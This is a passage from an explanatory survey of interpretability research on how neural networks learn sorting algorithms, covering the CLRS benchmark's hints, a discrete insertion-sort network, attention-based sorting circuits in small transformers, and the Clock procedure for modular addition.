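*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether training leads transformers to use gradient descent, even though most studies have concentrated on that candidate. It constructs a small transformer that computes the least-squares answer directly, using layer normalization for the division, and compares it with trained networks. The trained networks matched the construction only partially. They fitted the least-squares answer with the help of some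 further mechanism that the construction lacks, and in one training run the network may not have used layer normalization in its second layer for the division. The networks were also probably too shallow for a fair test of gradient descent, since even two gradient steps take three layers of simplified attention in a known construction. Gradient descent and the direct formula therefore both remain candidates.

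## Neural networks trained on the steps of a sorting algorithm

An engineer can choose a procedure and train a network on its steps, rather than train the network on answers and then try to work out its procedure. Veličković and Blundell (2021) argued for this approach in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They pointed out that a good sorting program works on lists of any length, while a neural network isn't guaranteed to work even on all lists of one length. They thought that networks able to execute algorithms might do better on unfamiliar inputs. For sorting, the usual test is *length generalization*, which means staying correct on lists longer than any in the training data.

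### Hints as training targets

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) turned 30 algorithms from a standard textbook into training data. The dataset, CLRS-30, contains four sorting algorithms: insertion sort, bubble sort, heap sort and quicksort. It leaves out merge sort because merge sort needs extra memory as it runs, and it wasn't clear how best to represent that memory.

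The benchmark is designed mainly for graph neural networks, which treat an input as a set of nodes that send each other messages. For sorting, each item in the list is a node that holds a number and its original position. At every step, each node combines the messages from all the other nodes and updates its state, which is typically a row of 128 numbers. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps on a longer list.

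The network outputs pointers, so it does not have to produce exact numbers. Each item points to the one just before it in sorted order, and the smallest points to itself. In the list 7, 2, 9, 4, the 9 points to the 7, the 7 to the 4, the 4 to the 2, and the 2 to itself.

A *hint* is an intermediate state of the reference algorithm that serves as an extra training target. For insertion sort, the hints at each step are the current pointers and two markers, one for the item being inserted and one for the place where it belongs. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives quicksort's left and right pointers as another example. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) writes the same states as text for language models. In this format, insertion sort turns 7, 2, 9, 4 into 2, 7, 9, 4, leaves it unchanged for one step because the 9 is already in place, and ends with 2, 4,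 7, 9.

Each step inserts one item, however far that item has to move. Veličković and colleagues skip the individual swaps because a node that receives information from all the others can find the right place in a single step.

The loss adds the error on the hints to the error on the output. In the notation of Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*,

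$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{hint}}$$

where *t* counts the steps. During training, the network sometimes receives the correct hints for the previous step in place of its own predictions, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. In testing it has only its own predictions.

Only the hints distinguish the four sorting tasks. Without them, the insertion-sort and quicksort data both consist of the same kind of random lists, with the same pointers as answers. Veličković and colleagues make this point and add that a small set of input-output pairs may not be enough to identify the underlying algorithm.

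In the first tests, networks trained with hints on lists of 16 items did poorly on lists of 64. On insertion sort, the best of five types of network got 71 per cent of the pointers right, and a standard message-passing network got 20 per cent.

### Training without hints

A year later, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, got better results on sorting by dropping the hints. They made three changes to the usual no-hint method. One was to keep the loop that networks trained with hints use to feed their predicted hints back in at the next step, but set no targets for it. Another was to remove the items' original positions, since these don't affect the sorted order of distinct numbers.

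The third change was an additional loss based on the fact that any comparison sort takes the same steps on lists with the same relative order, such as 7, 2, 9, 4 and 30, 5, 81, 12. For each training list, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova generated a second list with the same relative order, and the extra loss pushed the network to give corresponding items similar internal states at every step. This discourages procedures that depend on the size of the numbers, without favouring either insertion sort or quicksort.

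The table gives the percentage of correct pointers on lists of 64 items, after training on lists of up to 16. Hint-ReLIC, which Beatrice Bevilacqua and colleagues published earlier in 2023, is a more elaborate way of using hints.

| Reference algorithm | Standard, with hints | Hint-ReLIC | Standard, no hints | Improved, no hints | Improved, with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
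| Bubble sort | 79.9 | 92.9 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Quicksort | 70.5 | 93.3 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heap sort | 32.1 | 95.2 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 98.7 |

Without hints, there is only one sorting task, so each of the last two columns repeats a single figure. The standard no-hint scores differ only because each network ran for as many steps as its reference algorithm. With standard training, hints made little difference except on heap sort, where they lowered the score a lot. A score of 98.7 per cent still means an average of about 0.8 wrong pointers in a list of 64.

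These are old results, and researchers are still working on better ways to use hints. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), for example, reports consistent gains from adding a reconstruction task in which some hints are masked.

Hints can do harm partly because most textbook algorithms do one thing at a time, while a graph network updates all its nodes at once. Bubble sort compares two items per step. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, point out that the other nodes must meanwhile keep their information and ignore the messages they receive, which is hard to learn. They replaced bubble sort with *odd-even transposition sort*, which compares many neighbouring pairs in each round. On 7, 2, 9, 4, the first round compares positions 1 and 2, and also 3 and 4, and gives 2, 7, 4,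 9. The second compares positions 2 and 3 and gives 2, 4, 7, 9. Sorting *n* items takes at most *n* rounds, whereas the number of steps in bubble sort grows with the square of *n*.

Engelmayer and colleagues ran similar comparisons for searching and for a graph problem. They report that training on the parallel algorithms took drastically less time and often led to much better predictions. So this type of network learns some algorithms for a function more easily than others, even when it is trained on the steps of each one.

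### Decoding the answer early

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also compared the networks' predictions after each step with their final ones, using insertion sort on 64 items. Without hints, almost all the final pointers were in place after the first few steps. With hints, the pointers changed more sequentially, but the network related its intermediate pointers poorly to its final output. The researchers suggested that the network may treat the hints as a separate task from producing the answer.

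In September 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS-30 network on insertion sort, using lists of 16 numbers, and recorded the output loss and hint loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss barely moved. The network also predicted a representative hint poorly at all 15 steps. Their plot covers only 1,000 rounds of training, compared with the benchmark's usual 10,000, so the hint loss may well have fallen later.

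Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested how early the answer was available. The output decoder normally turns the nodes' internal states into pointers after the last step. They applied it after every step, without changing anything else about the run, and checked whether the pointers described a completely sorted list. The last column of the table shows how far insertion sort would have got.

| Step | Lists that already decode as sorted | Items insertion sort has put in order |
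|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 4 of 16 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 5 of 16 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 11 of 16 |

Of the 64 runs of the reference algorithm, five finished at step 14 and the rest at step 15. The last insertion changes nothing if the last item is already the largest, which is true of about one random list in 16. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the network's behaviour "rush-to-output".

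This is good evidence that the network wasn't following insertion sort. After four steps, insertion sort hasn't reached the last 11 items, so it has no information about where they belong. The decoder can compare pairs of nodes and may do some of the sorting. But it is the same at every step, so the rise from 5 lists to 52 must come from changes in the nodes' states.

It's much harder to say what the network was doing instead. Each item should point to the largest number smaller than its own. Since every node receives messages from every other node, all 16 could search for their numbers at the same time. The benchmark's designers relied on this parallelism when they skipped insertion sort's individual swaps, and it may have allowed the network to skip the one-by-one insertions too. Or the network may have estimated each item's rank and then refined the estimate over several steps. Either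 procedure would produce early answers, as would many others. Mylonas and Spyropoulos accept that an early answer doesn't prove which sorting procedure the network uses, and that they applied the decoder at steps where the network doesn't normally use it.

An early answer alone doesn't rule out insertion sort, because a program could work out the sorted list at once, store it, and still perform every insertion. If the CLRS network had done this, though, it should have been able to predict the hints, and it mostly couldn't.

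In other tasks, early answers can be guesses. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that had to decide whether one point in a graph could be reached from another, when information could travel only one link per step. The network was trained to give the final answer at every step, rather than to reproduce the intermediate states of an algorithm. After one step, it was right on about 65 to 70 per cent of paths with 12 links, although it couldn't have followed any of them to the end. It must have used some shortcut, and it failed on longer paths even when it had plenty of steps. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the sorting network, because a list counted as correct only if all 16 pointers were right.

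### Networks that reproduce every hint

The insertion-sort network hardly learned its hints, so we can't infer from its failure what happens when a network learns them perfectly. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied networks that did so on breadth-first search. This algorithm starts at one node of a graph, reaches its neighbours at the first step, their neighbours at the second, and so on. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far.

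In one experiment, 23 networks that differed only in their seeds were trained on 6,000 graphs with at most 16 nodes. Six failed on large graphs consisting of a chain of dense clusters, although they had reproduced every hint on every training graph. They followed the search correctly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. On a graph with 1,024 nodes, one network made its first such mistake at step 16 and had marked every node as reached by step 17.

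The networks failed because their inputs included the number of neighbours each node has, which breadth-first search doesn't need. Few nodes in the training graphs had as many neighbours as those in the dense clusters. The high values gradually shifted the network's internal state until it marked everything as reached. In training, 99 per cent of the graphs were too shallow for this to show, taking five steps or fewer to search. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set this input to a typical value, without retraining, all six networks worked perfectly. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also prevented the failure.

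Some of the benchmark's own networks failed in a similar way without this input, for unknown reasons. The experiments cover only breadth-first search, but there is no obvious reason why the same problem wouldn't occur with sorting. Hints provide more data than answers do, but two rules for getting from one step to the next can still agree on every step in the training data and disagree elsewhere, just as two programs can agree on short lists and disagree on long ones.

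### A network built for insertion sort

In these six networks, the problem built up in the internal state they carried from step to step. Clearing that state every four steps fixed five of them. A more thorough remedy is to allow each node only a few possible states, so that its state cannot drift. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) did this for six graph problems. The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and had perfect scores on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. They were also simple enough for the researchers to prove that the learned procedures work on any input.

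Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to sorting in a network they call *Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. The items form a chain, and each one exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Every position holds a number and has one of six states, which correspond to the variables in an insertion-sort program:

- *k* is the item that the sort is inserting.
- *i* is the item to its left.
- *j* is the position where the current insertion started.
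- *j* and *k* together mark the start of an insertion, when the two coincide.
- *next j* is the position where the next insertion will start.
- All other positions have no role.

Here is how the network should insert the 4 in the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 8 after sorting the first three items.

| Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 9 (*i*) | 4 (*j* and *k*) | 8 (*next j*) | 9 > 4, swap |
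| 2 | 7 (*i*) | 4 (*k*) | 9 (*j*) | 8 (*next j*) | 7 > 4, swap |
| 2 (*i*) | 4 (*k*) | 7 | 9 (*j*) | 8 (*next j*) | 2 < 4, stop |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 (*i*) | 8 (*j* and *k*) | 9 > 8, swap |

Unlike the benchmark's version, this one includes every swap. To move the numbers, the network calculates a gate $g_{mv}$ for each link from a position *m* to its neighbour *v*. In testing, the gate is either 0 or 1, and the new number at *v* is

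$$s_v' = \sum_m g_{mv}\, s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_m g_{mv}\Big) s_v .$$

If all the gates into *v* are 0, its number stays the same. In the first row of the table, the gates between positions 3 and 4 should be 1 in both directions, so that the two positions swap numbers. A separate part of the network chooses the states for the next step. Only the numbers and the states carry over to the next step, so the network has nowhere to store an answer it has computed early.

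The third row shows why messages between neighbours aren't enough. The 8 has to become the new *j* because the 2 and the 4, three positions away, didn't swap. In a longer list, the distance could be a hundred positions. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a central node that gathers information from every link in the chain and broadcasts a summary to all positions.

The network was trained on lists of 16 numbers, with the correct state and number given for every position at every step. Its central node was also trained directly to predict whether the current insertion would continue or stop. The trained network sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128, and all its states matched those of the reference algorithm. Sorting a random list of 128 items takes 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, and the network had to work from its own earlier results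 throughout.

This is much stronger evidence than a correct output because it covers the whole trace. The weights might still calculate each step in more than one way, but the sequence of steps is that of insertion sort.

When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed the separate target for the central node, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. The architecture was unchanged, and the network still received the correct states and numbers during training. The central node had access to all the information about when to stop, and they had originally expected it to learn this from the other targets.

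A network can learn to run insertion sort, but in this case the designers had to supply most of the algorithm. They chose the chain, the six states and the way numbers move between neighbours, and they gave the network the result of every comparison. The network had only to learn when to swap, how the states change, and which link the central node should attend to. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that the design is specific to insertion sort. Another algorithm would need its own graph, states and perhaps central signal, and they leave open whether a network could discover these.

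They also have no proof that the network works on lists of every length. The central node spreads its attention over all the links in the chain, counted once in each direction, which makes 30 for 16 items and 254 for 128. The link that matters could therefore get a smaller share of the attention as lists grow. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoided this in their graph networks by making each node attend to a single message.

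## Transformers trained only on sorted lists

Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to build most of insertion sort into their network before it followed the algorithm. Engineers who train a transformer to sort usually give it only unsorted lists and their sorted versions. Small transformers trained this way often sort by repeatedly finding the next larger number, which resembles selection sort but isn't the same. If a network has more heads or layers than it needs, different training runs can produce different versions of this procedure, and some versions fail on lists that others sort correctly.

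### Finding the next larger number

In *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023), Callum McDougall asked readers to work out how a small transformer sorts. Each training example is a row with an unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list, such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8. From the separator onward, the network has to predict the next number in the row, which here means 3, then 5, then 8. It has one attention layer and none of the other processing blocks that transformers normally contain.

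*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) divides the trained network's calculation into two parts. One determines how much attention each earlier number gets, and gives most of it to numbers slightly larger than the one just written. The other determines how that attention affects the output, and mainly makes the network more likely to write the numbers that received it. Together, the two parts copy the smallest number in the input that is larger than the last one written.

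| Last item written | Larger numbers in the input | Number with most attention | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 3, 5, 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

To divide its attention, the network gives each position $s$ a score $\alpha_s$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{\alpha_s}}{\sum_r e^{\alpha_r}}$$

Suppose the network has just written 3, the number 5 has a score of 4, the number 8 has a score of 1, and all other scores are too low to matter. The 5 then gets about 95 per cent of the attention and the 8 gets the rest.

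Selection sort also picks out the numbers in ascending order, but it finds them through a chain of comparisons. On 8, 3, 5 it compares 3 with 8, then 5 with 3, and after a swap 5 with 8. The transformer doesn't compare numbers one after another or keep a running minimum. It calculates each number's score from that number and the number just written, so the score for the 5 doesn't depend on the 8. The scores affect each other only when they are converted to weights, which happens for all positions at once.

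The transformer relies on the last number it wrote instead of removing numbers from the list or marking them as used. This works only if all the numbers are different. On the list 5, 3, 5, it would write 3 and 5 and then find no larger number. The procedure also isn't a comparison sort in the usual sense, because the network treats each number as a label and must learn suitable scores for pairs of labels. A network trained on the numbers 0 to 50 therefore has no scores for 51.

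Several groups have found this pattern. Bagiński and Kolly (2023), in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, report that it was clearest in networks with one attention head, and that adding heads led to more complex algorithms. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, used a more automatic method. They rewrote a trained transformer as a program whose operations correspond to parts of the transformer, then simplified the program as long as it still matched the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of test inputs.

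For a network that sorts lists such as 10, 15, 4, 9, the simplified program gathers the numbers larger than the current one, puts most weight on the smallest of them, and keeps only that number. If no number is larger, the attention spreads over the list, which makes the program write the end-of-list marker.

"Copy the number with the most attention" is a simplification. In McDougall's network, when three numbers are close together, such as 20, 21 and 22, the 20 often gives more attention to 22 than to 21, but the network still writes 21. It can do this because attention to 22 also makes 21 a bit more likely, while attention to 21 makes 22 a bit less likely.

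### What two heads do

An attention layer can have several *heads*, each of which calculates its own scores. The layer adds their results. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network with two heads on 150,000 lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Its vocabulary had 52 tokens, one for each number and one for the separator. One head would have been enough, so they studied how the network used both.

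The network learned to sort within a few hundred training steps. At first both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, but later they split the numbers between them, which Urdshals and Urdshals call *vocabulary-splitting*. In McDougall's network, one head handled numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handled most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals also estimated how far the weights could move from the trained solution without raising the loss much. A solution counts as simpler if its weights have more room to move, and by this measure the network became simpler when the heads split the numbers.

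Urdshals and Urdshals also trained networks on lists whose neighbouring numbers were closer together. The heads first split the range, as before, but then one head gradually took over all of it. The other head came to attend to the same numbers but made the network less likely to output them, which is known as *copy-suppression*. When they blanked out the suppressing head, the network still sorted every list correctly, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions became less certain. In a third arrangement, *1-head sorting*, one head does all the sorting and the other head's weights shrink to nearly zero.

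Urdshals and Urdshals identify the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists (2 and 3 in the list 3, 5, 8) as one of the main causes of these differences. In one series of experiments, they kept the average gap at about 5 and varied the range of gaps allowed in the training data.

| Gaps allowed | Variance of the gaps | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 6.8 | 1-head sorting |
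| 2 to 12 | 7.6 | Copy-suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| 2 to 21 | 10.8 | Vocabulary-splitting |

They suggest that training on more varied lists favors the use of a second head. They also propose an explanation for the size of the ranges. Suppose the network has just written 10, and the list also contains 12 and 15. If the score falls steadily from each number to the next, the scores for 12 and 15 differ by three times that fall. When the numbers are closer together, the fall has to be steeper, and a head can produce a steeper fall over a short range than over a long one. In the experiments, the heads did split the numbers into shorter ranges when the average gap was smaller. But Urdshals and Urdshals didn't test the explanation by changing the scores directly.

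The average gap and the variance alone don't determine which algorithm a network learns. Networks trained on lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 learned copy-suppression, but those trained on lists of 22 numbers with almost the same average and variance learned vocabulary-splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals tried only a few seeds and classified the networks by eye.

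Whether the three arrangements count as different algorithms depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Blass and colleagues argued about sorting programs. All three find the next larger number and copy it. But the difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to remove one head, because removal is harmless under copy-suppression but ruins a network whose heads divide the numbers between them.

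### Sorting by swaps and by tallies

Finding the next larger number suits a network that writes its answer one number at a time. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead trained small transformers to sort lists of six or eight numbers by repeatedly choosing two neighbours to swap. They learned without being shown the right swaps, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a swap that left the list sorted and −0.001 for every other swap.

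Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to being sorted, so the network can take such pairs in any order and still finish in the fewest possible swaps. Bubble sort takes them from left to right, but the trained networks mostly used a different rule, based on attention scores. In the last row of these scores, larger numbers tended to have higher scores. In about 76 per cent of cases, the accurate networks swapped the two neighbours whose scores differed most, and in more than 90 per cent they chose one of the two pairs with the largest differences. Six numbers form five neighbouring pairs, so a random choice would match the top pair 20 per cent of the time.

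Bhalla and colleagues also varied the networks' width, the number of values that represent each position. On lists of six, a width of about 6 was enough for nearly perfect accuracy, but the ordering of the scores and the choice of the top pair kept becoming more consistent up to a width of about 30. So two networks could be equally accurate even though one followed the rule much more closely. Bhalla and colleagues found a correlation between scores and swaps, but didn't change the scores to see whether the swaps changed too.

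Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, trained transformers to write the whole sorted list at once, with one number at each position. They had also written a sorting program that a transformer with two layers could carry out. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. In the list 8, 3, 5, two numbers are smaller than 8, so 8 goes third.

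The best network trained at this size got 99.96 per cent of outputs right, but its attention patterns didn't match the program's. Weiss and colleagues then trained a transformer with the program's attention patterns as extra targets, much as the CLRS benchmark uses hints. This network reproduced the patterns and got 99 per cent of outputs right.

Networks with only one layer sorted about equally well. Their attention was spread almost evenly over the list, so Weiss and colleagues inferred that the networks were tallying how often each of only 100 possible numbers occurred. Each position can work out its output from the tally. The second position, for example, outputs the second-smallest number, counting repeats. Weiss and colleagues call this bucket sort, and it is close to the counting sort described earlier. Unlike searching for the next larger number, this method also works when numbers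 repeat.

### One stage or two

Weiss and colleagues showed that one attention layer can be enough to sort a list. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied networks with two in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. Like McDougall's, their networks write the sorted list one number at a time. Each layer has one attention head, followed by a block that processes each position separately. The networks get no direct information about each number's position, because networks that use exact positions tend to fail on longer lists.

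Most of the networks were trained on lists of 16 different numbers from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256. Each of the 60,000 training steps used 4,096 new lists, for a total of about 246 million. All the networks could sort lists of 16 without error long before training ended. The training data came in the same order for every network, so the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

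Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each network and left everything else in place. The networks fell into two groups. Some still sorted every list correctly, while the others got almost every list wrong. Removing the first attention layer ruined all of them. Gatmiry and colleagues call the procedure that doesn't need the second attention layer a *single-stage solution*, and the one that does a *two-stage solution*. (Networks trained on modular addition have a similar split, between procedures named the Clock and the Pizza, which the next section describes.)

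In a single-stage network, the position of the last number written gives most of its attention to the next larger number, and some to numbers slightly larger than that. Gatmiry and colleagues call the numbers that get a significant share the *candidate set*. With a threshold of 4 per cent of the attention, the set has about 3.6 members on average for lists of 16 numbers. The network sometimes writes the right number even when the wrong candidate gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that later parts of the network select the output from the candidate set.

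In a two-stage network, each attention layer has only about 1.5 candidates on average. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the two layers divide the steps between them according to the gap to the next number. If a list contains 100, 101 and 130, the first layer would mostly handle the step from 100 to 101, and the second the step from 101 to 130. Without the second attention layer, most two-stage networks failed on the list as a whole but still got every step with a gap of 1 right. A minority made mistakes even at a gap of 1, so two-stage networks don't all divide the steps in the same way.

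The researchers also tested this by intervening on 23 two-stage networks, trained on lists of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one test, they forced the first layer's attention onto a wrong number, but only along the path that bypasses the second attention layer. In the other, they forced the second layer's attention onto the wrong number. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the first layer almost never changed the output to the wrong number, while redirecting the second almost always did. At a gap of 1, either intervention could work, depending on the network, and in about 20 per cent of cases both worked when applied separately.

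This is good evidence that the second layer controls the output at large gaps. How the layers divide the computation at small gaps is less clear, and Gatmiry and colleagues still call this division a hypothesis.

### An upper limit for the search

At typical gaps, the second attention layer gives most of its attention to the right number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps the second by providing an upper limit for its search. They call this a hint, but unlike the hints in the CLRS benchmark it isn't a training target. To study it, they write the second layer's attention score as

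$$s(z,x,t,y) = q(z,x)^{\top} k(t,y)$$

Here *z* is the last number written and *t* is a number that might come next. The first layer has mixed information from other positions into both, where *x* is the number that *z* attended to and *y* is the number that *t* attended to. The functions *q* and *k* turn each pair into a row of values, and the score is the sum of the products of matching values in the two rows. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the first layer gives all its attention to a single number.

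The score depended strongly on *x* and hardly at all on *y*. It was high when *t* lay between *z* and *x*. Suppose the network has just written 250, the first layer attends to 263, and the list also contains 258. The second layer then only has to find the smallest suitable number between 250 and 263.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by choosing *x* themselves after the network had written 250. As they raised *x*, the number with the highest score in the second layer also rose, levelling off at around 300. It usually stayed between 250 and *x*. The pattern did not hold when *x* was very close to 250. When they divided the first layer's attention among two, three or four numbers, the smallest had the most influence.

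These interventions show that the first layer's attention affects where the second layer attends. The smaller search range may also make the second layer more accurate and help the network with longer lists, but this is still a hypothesis. For very small gaps, which are the most common in long lists, the first layer probably helps more by contributing directly to the answer than by narrowing the second layer's search.

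### Longer lists and consecutive numbers

On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks sorted almost perfectly at every length up to the full range of numbers, while the single-stage networks made more and more mistakes as the lists grew. The single-stage networks failed even on lists of 256 numbers from 1 to 256, which contain every number, so the right answer is to count from 1 to 256.

Gatmiry and colleagues explain the difference by the gaps. If a list has *K* different numbers chosen at random from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. With *N* = 256, this gives:

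| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps that are exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A training list of 16 contains about one gap of 1 on average. The single-stage networks sort such lists perfectly, so they must be able to handle an isolated pair of consecutive numbers. But training lists almost never contain many numbers close together, and these clusters are likely to be harder for a network whose attention is spread over several candidates. On lists eight times the training length, the first attention layer had about 8.7 candidates in single-stage networks and 3.1 in two-stage networks.

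Single-stage networks also fail on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in random order. Only about one random list in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> is like this, so it is very unlikely that any appeared in training. The two-stage networks sort these lists correctly, so the two groups aren't functionally equivalent even on lists of 16, although both had perfect scores on random lists of that length.

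The failure of single-stage solutions depends on the training lists. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89 per cent of the numbers right when all 32 were consecutive, and those trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes on 64 consecutive numbers. Two-stage networks trained on lists shorter than 16 varied a lot in how well they sorted longer lists, and none sorted perfectly at every length.

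Every network that Gatmiry and colleagues tested could handle gaps up to a certain size, then failed abruptly on larger ones. Two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps than single-stage networks, but the limit fell for both as the training lists got longer. Either kind can therefore fail on a list with one very large gap.

A second head in each layer also helps networks sort longer lists. In another experiment, the researchers gave each layer two heads and chose settings that made every network single-stage. All of these networks sorted longer lists well, as did networks with a single layer and two heads. Among networks with four layers and one head per layer, those that needed only the first attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that needed two or more succeeded. Performance on longer lists therefore distinguishes one-stage from two-stage networks only when each layer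 has one head.

### Steering between the two solutions

The *initialization scale* is the typical size of a network's random starting weights. Gatmiry and colleagues tried different scales for the two layers, with 100 seeds for each combination, on lists of 16 numbers from a vocabulary of 128.

| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
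| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

Increasing one layer's starting weights by 20 or 30 per cent was enough to decide the result for every seed. Both solutions reach nearly zero loss on the same kind of data, so the preference comes from the starting weights. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger adjustments early in training and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has a role, little error remains to train the second.

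Steering doesn't guarantee good results on longer lists. When the second layer started with much larger weights than the first, some of the resulting two-stage networks relied too heavily on the second layer and did worse. Scaling the initial weights of both layers together had a less regular effect. About half the seeds gave two-stage solutions at very small scales and hardly any did at very large ones, but the share rose and fell in between.

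Vocabulary size and network width also affected whether a network was single-stage or two-stage. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, nearly all the networks were single-stage, and with 512 most were two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues think that neighbouring numbers are harder for a single attention layer to distinguish when the vocabulary is larger. Width had the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256, all the networks that learned to sort were two-stage at a width of 32, and none were at a width of 80. Wider networks have more room to represent the numbers differently, which may make a single layer sufficient. By this account, networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for one layer alone.

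### Finding the minimum

Two stages are not always better for longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same type of network to find only the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better than two-stage networks as the lists got longer.

These lists had 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. The two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, and the single-stage networks did better on such lists. As in sorting, the numbers are closer together in longer lists, but here the two-stage solution is the one that handles this badly. The two smallest numbers are about 240 apart on average in a list of 16, but only about 4 apart in a list of 1,000.

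The two-stage networks were better at some lists with duplicates. Suppose the minimum appears once with an attention score of $a_1$, and the next smallest number appears *n* times with a score of $a_2$ each time. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad\text{or}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

The scores must differ by more than 2.3 with ten copies, and by more than 4.6 with a hundred. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that a second attention layer helps the network make these larger distinctions.

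They also tried a task in which the network pays out a sum of money by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 10, for example, a sum of 17 leaves 7, then 2, then 1, then 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better when there were more kinds of coin. But without that layer, some networks lost all their accuracy, some lost none, and many were in between, so they didn't form two separate groups.

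## Networks trained on modular addition, and how many algorithms they learn

Single-stage and two-stage sorting networks give different answers on some lists, so an observer can tell them apart by testing those lists. Researchers have described two procedures in networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both procedures can be correct on every possible input, in which case their answers alone don't distinguish them.

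Addition *modulo* 12 works like a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. The result is the remainder when the sum is divided by 12. Modulo *p*, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, so there are *p*² pairs to add. Many of the experiments use *p* = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, few enough to test them all.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this task to study *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets the remaining examples right. They found that the sudden improvement came from a procedure for adding the numbers that had gradually grown stronger in the weights. The memorised answers faded after this procedure had developed.

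### The Clock

In this procedure, now known as the *Clock*, the network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where *k* is a whole number. If *k* is 1, the numbers stand in their usual order, as on a clock face. If *k* is 3, each number is three places further round than the one before. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the point for the sum:

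$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Adding angles takes care of the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, the network compares this point with the point for each possible answer *c*. It multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives *c* the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

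The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer (for prime *p*), and the network outputs the number with the highest score. Most networks use several circles with different values of *k* and add up the scores. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

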